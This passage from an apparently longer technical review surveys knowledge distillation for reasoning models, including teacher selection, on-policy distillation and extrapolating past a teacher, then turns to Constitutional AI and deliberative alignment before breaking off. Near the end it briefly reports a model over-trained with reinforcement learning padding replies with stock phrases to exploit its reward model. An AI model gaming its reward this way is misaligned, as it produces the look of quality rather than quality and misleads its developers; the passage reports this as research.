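The student closed 78% of the gap between the reinforcement learning model and R1 on AIME, but only 43% on GPQA. This is probably because GPQA's science questions also test knowledge, which reasoning traces convey less well than methods, and because the dataset contained few science questions. Size may also matter, since the 70B Llama student scored 65.2% on GPQA, higher than the 32B student, but only 70.0% on AIME, which was lower.

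DeepSeek's researchers conclude that distilling a stronger model into a small one works very well, while large-scale reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still perform worse. They add that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation transfers abilities that a model already has, so another method has to produce them first.

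The first conclusion holds for a developer who already has a strong teacher. The comparison leaves out the cost of training that teacher, and it tests only one reinforcement learning recipe at one model size. It also measures only single-attempt accuracy, though Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7B model beat its base model at every number of attempts.

### The earlier failure to imitate ChatGPT

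Two years before R1, distillation looked much less promising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on automatic tests, the fine-tuned models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, fluent style but not its accuracy. The researchers concluded that developers of open models would gain more from improving their base models than from imitating proprietary ones.

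The exception for heavily covered tasks partly reconciles the two results. DeepSeek's dataset is mostly mathematics and code, and the students trained on it did best on tests of those subjects. The students' base models were also much stronger than those of 2023, so they could learn more from the reasoning in their training data.

The demonstrations also differ in content, because a chat response gives only a finished answer, whereas an R1 trace includes the false starts and the checking. Even copying the style of such a trace can help. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) looked for the tokens whose ranking in the student's predictions changed most after training on long traces or a large teacher's responses. These were mainly expressive words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A model that has learned to write "wait" in the middle of a solution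 has probably also learned to recheck the previous step. That would explain why Yuan and colleagues' students improved after training on traces with wrong answers.

### Better solvers can be worse teachers

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, tested whether the strongest model available is always the best teacher, as it would be if a student simply absorbed its teacher's ability. The work was part of OpenThoughts, a project to build open datasets for training reasoning models. In each of more than 1,000 experiments, they varied one step in making a dataset, usually of 31,600 demonstrations, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result.

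QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than R1, although R1 is the better problem-solver. R1 leads by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, another science test. When the two models answered the same mathematics questions, students trained on QwQ-32B's answers averaged 44.2% over eight tests, while those trained on R1's averaged 41.6%. With coding questions, the averages were 44.2% and 42.3%. Students of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged about 30%.

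Guha and colleagues also found that checking the teacher's answers made almost no difference. Training on a random half of 63,200 responses to mathematics questions gave an average score of 41.6%, compared with 40.0% for a half chosen from responses that another model had verified and 41.9% for the whole pool. A strong teacher is usually right, so a filter has few mistakes to remove, and it may throw out useful attempts at hard problems. Filtering mattered far more when Yuan and colleagues tested a 0.5B teacher, whose unfiltered traces made its student worse.

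Sampling 16 responses to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions. The project combined these choices and trained a 7B model on 1.2 million demonstrations from QwQ-32B. It averaged 55.3% on 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's 7B student. The two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5, so the data may not account for the whole difference in scores.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, compared teachers more broadly. They had 11 reasoning models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five pretrained base models on each set of traces. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests for some of the pairs:

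| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B after training | Llama-3.1-8B after training | Qwen2.5-3B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1% | 77.1% | 28.1% | 29.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 66.7% | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 76.8% | 28.2% | 33.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 77.4% | 27.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5% | 74.6% | 26.5% | 34.2% |

The 3B student learned most from Qwen3-8B, which has the lowest score of these five teachers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was a poor teacher for every student despite its high score. Yang and colleagues suspect that its reasoning style was too unfamiliar for the students to learn. R1 was nearly the best teacher for the 14B and Llama students but a mediocre one for the 3B student.

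### Informative alignment

Training a model on its own solutions works well partly because their wording is familiar. A trace must also contain something the student could not have predicted, or it would teach the student nothing. Yang and colleagues call this balance between familiarity and novelty "informative alignment", and they propose a way to measure it before any training.

The measure uses two numbers for each token in a trace. Surprisal is −log p, where p is the student's probability for that token, so it equals the token's contribution to the training loss. Rank is the token's place when the student's possible next tokens are listed from most to least probable. A token can have a low probability and still rank near the top if the student is undecided between many options. The rank-surprisal ratio of a trace is

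RSR = Σₜ rank(yₜ) / Σₜ −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and a lower value should mean a better trace for that student.

Three traces of three tokens each illustrate the ratio of summed rank to summed surprisal. In the first, every token is the student's top choice, with probability 0.9, and the ratio is 3 / 0.32, or about 9.5. The second differs only in its last token, which has a probability of 0.1 but still ranks third, so the ratio is 5 / 2.51, or about 2.0. In the third, the last token has a probability of 0.001 and ranks 50th, so the ratio is 52 / 7.12, or about 7.3. The second trace has the lowest ratio because its last token is improbable for the student but still ranks near the top.

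Surprisal alone gives worse predictions. For the student Qwen2.5-7B, traces from Magistral-Small had an average surprisal of 0.55 and led to a score of 47.6%, those from Qwen3-8B had 0.65 and led to 52.0%, and those from GPT-OSS-20B had 1.36 and led to 42.7%. Qwen3-8B, the best teacher of the three, was in the middle on surprisal but had the lowest ratio.

Ranking the 11 teachers by the ratio closely matched ranking them by the students' final scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 over the five students. The ratio also did better than existing measures at selecting individual traces and at choosing a teacher from a small sample. Calculating it takes one pass of the student over each trace.

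This evidence comes from mathematics. Four of the five students and five of the 11 teachers also belong to the Qwen family, so some traces could be familiar to the students for reasons unrelated to their value as training data. But family alone doesn't explain the results, since the Llama student also did best with a Qwen teacher.

### The dispute over small students and long traces

The 3B student's poor results with R1 fit an older idea called the capacity gap, according to which a student learns badly from a teacher far above its level. Li, Yue and colleagues tested it for reasoning by fine-tuning ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They compared long, reflective solutions from a preview version of QwQ-32B with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Average scores on five mathematics tests were:

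| Student | Trained on long traces | Trained on short traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% |

Students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short traces, while larger students did better with long ones. Teacher size mattered less. Only the 0.5B, 1B and 1.5B students did better with a 3B teacher than with a 72B one, and for the 1.5B student the difference was less than a point. As a remedy, Li and colleagues mixed one long trace with every four short ones, which raised the 3B student's score to 45.9%.

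*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated these experiments with the published code and data, and also reported the students' scores before distillation. In most cases, distillation had lowered the student's score. The students were instruction-tuned models that could already do much of this mathematics, and training on a teacher's solutions may have overwritten some of that ability. In those cases, comparing long and short traces shows which harms the student less, not which teaches it more.

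They also object that the earlier study trained only on problems that both teachers had solved. This isolates the effect of the writing, but it removes a strong teacher's main advantages, which are solving more problems and harder ones. They add that a proposed remedy for the gap had seemed to work largely because its training settings led to fewer updates to the model.

Kajitsuka and colleagues ran their own test on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, on which the teachers led the untrained students by more than 30 points. Each student was smaller than its teacher and was trained on all the problems the teacher had solved. Distillation now usually helped. They found signs of a capacity gap on eight of the 11 tasks where it helped consistently when they compared teachers of different sizes, but on only two of 10 when they compared long and short traces. When one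 teacher was much better than the other at a task, its students did at least as well as the other's.

They do not rule out the gap. The size comparison even supports it, and a teacher's larger supply of solved problems could hide a gap that a controlled test would reveal. But for a developer choosing a teacher, that supply is part of what the teacher offers.

DeepSeek's 1.5B student also shows that a very small model can learn from long traces. It scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model in mid-2024. It was trained on about a hundred times as many demonstrations as the students in the MATH experiments, and it started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. Li and colleagues found a smaller gap in such specialised models, and they suspect that much of the difficulty comes from a lack of subject knowledge.

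### What the written reasoning contributes

A demonstration of a practical task contains actions as well as reasoning, so researchers can remove the reasoning and measure how much worse the student performs. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) did this for agents that operate websites. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 3,000 tasks for six sites, including an online shop and a discussion forum, and then attempted them. Each task came with a hint, hidden from the agent, about what a successful outcome would look like. Another copy of Gemini used the hint to judge the attempt. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, trained on every step of the 2,322 attempts that passed.

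On WebArena, a test of 381 new tasks on the same sites, the student's success rate rose from 31.0% to 41.5%, about halfway to its teacher's 51.2%. With only the actions and no written reasoning, the student reached 33.6%, so about three quarters of the gain depended on the reasoning. Besides showing what to click on one page, demonstrations with reasoning give the purpose of the click, which can apply to other pages.

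The student improved even more on an office platform that was absent from the training data, from 33.3% to 51.5%. The platform's tasks involve filling in forms and filtering lists, which the student had practised on other sites.

Gemini completed more of the training tasks when the researchers limited how long it could think. Filtering mattered more than in OpenThoughts, since training on nearly all of the attempts, including failures, gave only 37.0%. Gemini failed between 15% and 31% of the tasks, depending on the site, and a failed attempt on a website can consist largely of wrong clicks. Lù and Reddy did not measure how often the judge accepted a failure, so even the filtered set may contain some failed attempts.

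### Problems that the teacher cannot solve

When the teacher fails every attempt at a problem, none of its solutions pass the filter. The hardest problems therefore tend to drop out of the student's training set, as they do when a model trains on its own solutions. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, call this the teacher ceiling. Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, failed all 64 attempts on about 13% of the problems in AIME 2025.

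Sampling more attempts from the teacher improves the student only slightly. When the teacher made 128 attempts at each training problem instead of 30, a 14B student's average score on five tests rose from 49.3% to 50.8%.

Zhang and colleagues instead give the teacher a hint. For problems it solves in fewer than half of its attempts, they provide the correct answer and prompt it for a derivation, which is STaR's rationalisation applied to a teacher. For problems it solves at most once in 30 attempts, they also keep the beginning of a failed attempt and have the teacher continue it with the answer provided. They choose where to cut the attempt by calculating the entropy of the teacher's predictions at each step, which is high when many next tokens are plausible, and cutting just before the sharpest rise. They search only the first third of the attempt because an early mistake in the plan spoils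 everything that follows, so later uncertainty matters less.

A teacher that knows the answer may jump to it without a proper argument. For each step of a hinted trace, the researchers therefore calculate

R = perplexity of the step / (−log p(answer | the trace so far) + 0.01)

The ratio is high when the teacher assigns a low probability to a step but, right after that step, a probability near 1 to the answer. For example, a step with a perplexity of 4 that leaves the answer's negative log-probability at 0.05 has a ratio of about 67. An ordinary step with a perplexity of 1.3 that leaves the answer's negative log-probability at 2 has a ratio of about 0.6. The researchers ignore the last two steps, where stating the answer is legitimate, and discard the 20% of traces with the highest peak ratios.

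They applied the method to 919 past AIME problems. One student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained first on the ordinary solutions, then also on those written with the answer in view, and finally on the repaired attempts as well. It averaged 58.9% over the five tests, compared with 51.1% for rejection sampling with the same number of attempts. On AIME 2024, the scores were 54.0% and 34.2%. The gain was smaller for Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model that started at a higher level. It averaged 66.5% with the method and 63.7% with rejection sampling.

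The hints explain only part of this gain. When the 14B student trained on the same data in one mixture instead of three stages, it scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, so the order of training accounted for about half of the gain on that test. Leaving out the filter for suspicious jumps lowered the score to 42.1%, which supports the evidence from Peng and colleagues that reasoning written with the answer in view can harm a student.

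Hints therefore let the teacher solve more problems, but only those whose solution it can derive once it knows the answer, and somebody has to supply that answer. Zhang and colleagues accept that no hint is likely to help with a problem that needs knowledge or methods the teacher lacks entirely. The filter also measures only how predictable each step is, so an invalid argument can pass if its steps are predictable.

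### Distillation between companies

DeepSeek distilled its own model and gave away the resulting smaller models. The dispute between American and Chinese laboratories, however, is about distilling a model without its owner's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' responses to build competing models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own.

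In the R1 paper, DeepSeek says that it trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately include text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of pretraining. It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained a "significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek also reports an experiment relevant to the accusation. The company applied its reinforcement learning method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Qwen2-Math-7B's original training data therefore could not have included that model's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can thus improve reasoning without traces from OpenAI's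 reasoning models. The experiment provides little evidence about how much the far larger R1 gained from OpenAI text in its pretraining data.

Even proof that a laboratory had used another company's responses would not show how much its model improved as a result.

One possible sign of that effect is how closely Chinese models follow American ones. One would expect a short lag if Chinese laboratories were learning from American models' responses, but also if they were capable laboratories that did their own pretraining and reinforcement learning and read the same published research.

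The lag reflects all of these influences, along with differences in computing power and in when each company chooses to release a model. It is impossible to tell from the observed lag whether it would have been much longer without distillation or almost the same. The lag also depends on which tests are used to measure it. The 32B student came much closer to R1 in competition mathematics than in science, so a distilled model can look nearly level with its teacher on one set of tests and far behind on another.

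Isolating the effect would require training the same base model with and without the other company's responses, keeping everything else equal. DeepSeek's two 32B models come closest to this, and they differ by 25.6 points on AIME 2024. But that figure measures the benefit of 800,000 complete traces from a known teacher to a student a twentieth of the teacher's size. A laboratory that already has its own large reasoning model, and only part of another company's output, could gain far less.

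## Distillation methods that aim past the teacher

A student trained on a teacher's finished text sees only the situations the teacher got into. When the student writes on its own, a bad step can leave it with a partial solution unlike any in its training data, where another bad step is more likely. Even if only 1% of its steps are bad, 63% of its 100-step responses will contain at least one. DeepSeek-R1's traces include false starts and corrections, but a small student makes different mistakes and gets no practice at recovering from them.

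On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the student write the responses and the teacher score them. The plain version trains the student to match the teacher, while newer versions use the same scores to try to make the student better than the teacher.

### Scoring the student's own text

Each round of on-policy distillation has four steps:

1. The student writes a response to a problem.
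2. The teacher reads the response and calculates the probability that it would have given to each token.
3. A program gives each token the score log π_T − log π, where π_T is the teacher's probability and π is the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, the score is −2.3. If the teacher gave it 90%, the score is +0.6. The average score over the student's own writing is minus the reverse KL divergence,

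KL(π ‖ π_T) = Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / π_T(y) )

so raising the scores lowers the divergence. Reverse KL is large when the student often writes something that the teacher almost never would. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimises forward KL, KL(π_T ‖ π), which is large when the student almost never writes something that the teacher often does.

The scores also show where a response went wrong, whereas RLVR gives one score to the whole response. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The tokens that began the misguided phrases received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received none, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

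Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) introduced the approach in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* as part of generalised knowledge distillation, a broader method that can mix student-written text with a fixed dataset and use either direction of KL. They trained small T5 models from Google with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. Training on the students' own text improved them 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

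Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, compared the computation needed for on-policy distillation and for fine-tuning on a reasoning task. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on reasoning traces for 400,000 prompts, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. The company extrapolated from earlier results to estimate that fine-tuning on more traces would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation. The higher figure includes the computation used to generate the traces.

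The company also quotes results from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose work inspired the experiment. A similar model reached 74.4% after 1,800 hours of processor time with on-policy distillation, and 67.6% after 17,920 hours with reinforcement learning. These hours don't include training the teacher.

### Why the plain method stops at the teacher

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. A student that matches its teacher exactly therefore has nothing left to learn from it, and a student that starts out better than its teacher can get worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a 1.5B teacher that scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 to train a 7B student that started at 56.7%. The student's score fell to about 50%.

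Training may also leave the student well short of the teacher, because under reverse KL the student is slow to learn steps it rarely takes. To show this, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, deliberately trained teachers to end a list one item early about 20% of the time, a mistake their students almost never made. Within 42 training steps, forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05.

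Reverse KL changes a token's logit in proportion to the student's own probability of writing that token. In a simplified calculation by Li and colleagues, a student that makes the error 0.07% of the time is pushed toward it about 50 times less strongly than under forward KL. This only partly protects students. Some picked up the error with longer training, and Qwen3 students that already made it in as few as 0.1% of responses picked it up within the 42 steps.

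The student is also likely to be slow to learn a good step that it almost never takes, so on-policy distillation still depends on which steps the student already samples. Thinking Machines Lab therefore starts with ordinary fine-tuning on teacher-written text, which can make unfamiliar tokens more likely.

### The teacher's shift as a reward

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, found a way to aim past the teacher by rewriting the objective. They bring in a third model, the reference π_ref, which is usually the student before training. Adding and subtracting log π_ref turns the task of minimising KL(π ‖ π_T) into that of maximising

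E[ log( π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is reinforcement learning with a reward for responses that the teacher is more likely to write than the reference, and a penalty for moving away from the reference. The two terms have equal weight in plain on-policy distillation. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor λ:

J(π) = E[ λ · log( π_T / π_ref ) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms gives

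J(π) = E[ λ log π_T + (1 − λ) log π_ref − log π ] = log Z − KL(π ‖ π_λ)

where π_λ = π_ref^(1−λ) · π_T^λ / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It doesn't depend on the student, so J is highest when the student equals π_λ. Yang and colleagues state the same target in logarithms but leave out Z. In *D²-OPD*, Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) write the target with a proportionality sign, which agrees with the derivation.

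The target is the teacher at λ = 1 and lies between the reference and the teacher when λ is between 0 and 1. Above 1, it continues past the teacher in the same direction, which Yang and colleagues call reward extrapolation. Suppose the reference gives each of two possible steps a 50% probability, and the teacher gives them 70% and 30%. The target then gives the first step 70% at λ = 1 and 78% at λ = 1.5. This helps only if the first step is the better one. If the teacher's training had moved it toward a mistake, the student would learn to make that mistake 78% of the time.

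When the reference model gives every option equal probability, extrapolation is the same as sampling the teacher at a lower temperature, which is how the chess models surpassed their players. Otherwise the two methods differ, because extrapolation amplifies what changed between the reference and the teacher, even if the teacher still usually does something else. For example, if the reference takes a step 20% of the time and the teacher 40%, extrapolating with λ = 1.5 raises the teacher's 40% to 52%, while sampling at the corresponding temperature of 0.67 lowers it to 35%.

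### One student from two specialists

Yang and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B and trained one copy on mathematics and another on code, both with RLVR. They then used these specialists as teachers for the original model, either one at a time or together. The table gives average scores on four mathematics competitions and three coding tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4% | 52.4% |
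| Specialist teacher in that subject | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student of one specialist, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student of one specialist, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |
| Student of both specialists, λ = 1 | 46.4% | 60.6% |
| Student of both specialists, λ = 1.25 | 47.7% | 62.0% |

With λ = 1.25, the student distilled from both specialists beat the relevant teacher on all seven tests, although by only 0.3 points on one. Plain on-policy distillation roughly matched the teachers, as the theory predicts.

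The mathematics teacher might have needed more training. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised its average to 46.9%, still below the 48.0% that its student had reached after 50 steps of distillation. But when Yang and colleagues trained new teachers for 1,200 steps, the mathematics teacher reached 51.9%, well above any student of the earlier teacher. Extrapolating from the new teachers added only 0.3 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in code, where the gain was slightly larger than before. The student of both new teachers scored slightly below the mathematics teacher on one test. In mathematics, extrapolation seems mainly to have produced sooner some of the gains that longer reinforcement learning would have produced.

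A 4B student remained far behind its 30-billion-parameter teacher, which averaged 59.7% in mathematics. The student reached 35.1% with fine-tuning on the teacher's finished text, 42.6% with plain on-policy distillation, and 45.3% with λ = 1.25. Yang and colleagues found that extrapolation worked better when the reference was the teacher before reinforcement learning. The ratio then reflects what the teacher learned from that training, while a comparison with the student's base model also includes differences in size and knowledge.

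### When λ is too large

At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and results got worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting tokens with extreme ratios between teacher and reference probabilities. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of one in a million and the teacher gives it 1%. If the two models give all other tokens the same relative probabilities, the target gives that token about 9% at λ = 1.25 and 50% at λ = 1.5. A small error in the reference's probability for a very rare token can therefore change the target greatly. *REOPD* (2026) also warns that a few extreme ratios can dominate training when every token has the same λ.

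Extrapolation also magnifies real mistakes. If the reference makes an error 0.1% of the time and the teacher makes it 20% of the time, the target at λ = 1.4 gives that error a probability of about 69%. Li and colleagues confirmed that extrapolation amplifies an error once the student has learned it.

Fang and colleagues limit the risk by capping the KL divergence between the target and the teacher at each token, however extreme the ratios are. They also combine two directions, how the teacher changed during its own training and how it differs from the original student, and train with forward KL. A 4B base model with an 8B teacher averaged 47.2% on three mathematics tests, 19.6 points more than with plain on-policy distillation and 9.5 more than with the best competing method. These comparisons don't show whether the student surpassed its teacher.

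### Copying the change instead of the model

Feng and colleagues use the ratio differently, to let a weak teacher improve a stronger student. They compare the teacher before and after reinforcement learning and apply the change to the student's own starting point:

target ∝ π_student · ( π_T / π_T,before )^(1/α)

where α controls how strongly training holds the student near its starting point. Suppose the student takes the right step 80% of the time, and reinforcement learning has raised the teacher's rate from 50% to 60%. Imitating the teacher would lower the student to 60%. Applying the teacher's change with α = 1 multiplies the student's odds by 1.5 and raises it to 86%.

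With this method, the 7B student that had fallen to about 50% under plain on-policy distillation rose from 56.7% to 63.1%. Qwen3-4B, which is also stronger than the 1.5B teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Reinforcement learning on the small model took about 160 hours on 32 processors, half as long as on the 7B model. The transfer took another four hours on eight processors. For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the 7B model scored higher with this method than when trained directly.

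The method fails when the student writes text that is improbable under both versions of the teacher, because the ratio is then mostly noise. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each response worked better than training on 6,000, perhaps because the small teacher's ratios were less reliable later in a response.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a solution. It should therefore be better informed than the student and still write in a similar style.

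He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* that Qwen3 models got worse as they became more like teachers that could see the solution. The 1.7B model's average response shortened from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. A teacher that can see the solution has little need to hesitate or check, so the student learned to skip these steps too.

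An existing version of the method improved scores, but He and colleagues show that it pushed the student away from the teacher. This version puts a very low cap on each token's contribution to the loss, which removes the training signal from tokens that the teacher prefers. If the student splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the teacher gives 70% to the first, the capped loss trains the student toward giving that token 35%.

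The researchers then reversed the direction on purpose by training toward a target proportional to

π · ( π / π_T )ⁿ

With n = 1, this is extrapolation with λ = −1 and the current student as the reference. The 8B model's AIME 2024 score rose from 27.1% to 73.8%, its pass@16 rose from 60.0% to 93.3%, and its responses became 3.8 times as long. When the teacher saw a solution to a randomly chosen different problem, the 8B model still reached 71.5%. Both relevant and irrelevant solutions made the teacher less likely to write words such as "maybe", "however" and "wait". The gain therefore came mainly from longer reasoning and needed no information about the problem. With n = 1, responses kept growing until they hit the length limit, and accuracy fell to zero.

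He and colleagues switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, which is for long reasoning, in every experiment, so their method may largely have restored behaviour the models had already learned. After training, the 1.7B and 4B models scored 41.0% and 67.1% on AIME 2024. Feng and colleagues report higher scores, 48.3% and 72.5%, for the same models before any further training, apparently with thinking mode on.

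Ding and Zhang (2026) raise a similar doubt about ordinary teachers in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*. When a 4B teacher scored a student's final answers, 31% of the scores had the wrong sign, rewarding a wrong answer or penalising a right one. The share was 51% with a 235B teacher, because it penalised almost everything. Yet a student trained only on responses with wrongly signed scores improved about as much as usual.

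The researchers then removed the teacher and gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability. This performed as well as on-policy distillation. A version with larger penalties where the student was more uncertain reached 50.0% on AIME 2024 during training, compared with 35.1% for distillation. Consistent with this, Thinking Machines Lab had found that a student trained on repeated attempts at a single calculus problem roughly matched its teacher on AIME, although one problem can teach very little mathematics.

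Ding and Zhang's student was again Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, and its responses grew to about 12,000 tokens. They also report gains in other model families, but their main result doesn't separate new skill from longer reasoning. It also doesn't explain why Feng's students improved with a teacher's change even though imitating the same teacher made one of them worse.

### An expert's reasoning in the prompt

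The extra information can also come from a stronger model. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, gave the teacher either a correct solution by the student or reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.2. In both cases the teacher was a copy of the student that improved slowly along with it. For Qwen3-8B, the best scores within one hour and ten hours of training were:

| Task | Own solutions, 1 hour | Expert reasoning, 1 hour | Own solutions, 10 hours | Expert reasoning, 10 hours |
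|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 66.4% | 72.5% | 81.4% | 78.4% |
| Biology | 49.4% | 50.1% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Physics | 62.2% | 63.6% | 77.0% | 73.8% |
| Materials science | 67.6% | 72.5% | 74.5% | 76.7% |
| Using software tools | 63.6% | 63.3% | 65.7% | 64.6% |

Expert reasoning usually led to faster early gains but a lower final score, except in materials science. Shi and colleagues blame the lower score on the unfamiliar style of the expert's reasoning and on its staying fixed while the student's own solutions improve. The pattern was less regular for Olmo3-7B, an open model from another developer. With expert reasoning, it learned chemistry more slowly at first and ended with a higher biology score.

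A student can't supply its own solutions to problems it never solves, so Shi and colleagues show the teacher the correct answer and have it write the reasoning, as in STaR's rationalisation. With this reasoning in its prompt, the teacher then scores the student's attempts. Qwen3-8B reached 82.9% in chemistry this way. It also improved steadily on a maze puzzle that it had failed in all 16 attempts before training, while RLVR and training on its own solutions made no progress on that puzzle.

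In chemistry, the resulting responses were less than a fifth as long as those from RLVR, so teachers with extra information can help without lengthening the reasoning. The science questions probably need less trial and error than AIME problems, so shorter reasoning would do less harm.

### What surpassing the teacher amounts to

Combining sources is the best-supported way for a student to surpass its teacher. Yang and colleagues distilled two specialists into one student, which did about as well as each specialist in that specialist's subject, even without extrapolation. Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with a single teacher. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, which raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as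 teacher then raised the scores to 41% and 83%. The student ended up scoring far higher than its teacher on the documents and almost as high on following instructions.

Extrapolating from one teacher has added a point or two in comparisons where the teacher and student are the same size. The direction of the extrapolation comes from the teacher's reinforcement learning, which used answer keys and unit tests to determine which outputs were better. Raising λ moves the student further in that direction without any new check that doing so still improves its outputs.

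There is little evidence of new ability. Yang and colleagues also kept thinking mode off, and their best student scored 70.1% on AIME 2024, slightly below the 72.5% that Feng and colleagues report for the same 4B model before they trained it. Yang and colleagues' students wrote longer responses as λ rose, and the paper reports only average accuracy, not pass@k. The maze puzzle is a better candidate for new ability, but 16 failed attempts are still consistent with a low success rate, and the training needed the correct answers.

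## Model-written demonstrations of conduct

Answers to a mathematics problem can be checked against an answer key, but there is no answer key for conduct, such as how an assistant should reply to someone who wants to break into a neighbour's wifi. Developers instead write principles, have a model write replies that follow them, and train on those replies. This method relies on a model's interpretation of the principles.

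### Constitutional AI: training on rewritten replies

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels marking which replies were harmful. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it often went along with harmful requests. The supervised stage has five steps:

1. The helpful model replies to a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour. In the wifi example, it recommends an app for the job.
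2. A program picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its reply. The model writes that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The program asks for a rewrite that removes the harm, and the model now advises against the hack.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with newly drawn principles until there are four rewrites.
5. The program drops the critiques and principles, and the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the rewrites.

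People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote another 140,335, which together yielded about 731,000 rewrites. To keep the new model useful, the researchers also trained it on the helpful model's replies to ordinary requests. They describe no filter on the rewrites, so the quality of the demonstrations depended on how well the model applied the principles.

Crowd workers found the new model less harmful than the helpful model that had written its demonstrations, but also less helpful. A model trained on human labels for both qualities did better on both than the new model. The helpful model could already write harmless replies when asked to revise its answers, and training taught the new model to write them without that prompt.

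The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewrites were generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique made almost no difference. Apparently, these models could already write a harmless reply when asked for one.

A second stage used reinforcement learning, with a model choosing the less harmful of two replies according to a principle. This reduced harm much further. But with too much training, the assistant added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts, a sign that it was exploiting the reward model.

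### Deliberative alignment: training on reasoning about the rules

Constitutional AI's training data contains good replies but not the principles behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that a model trained this way has to work out the rules from examples, and that it should learn the text of the rules and how to reason with them. The method has five steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
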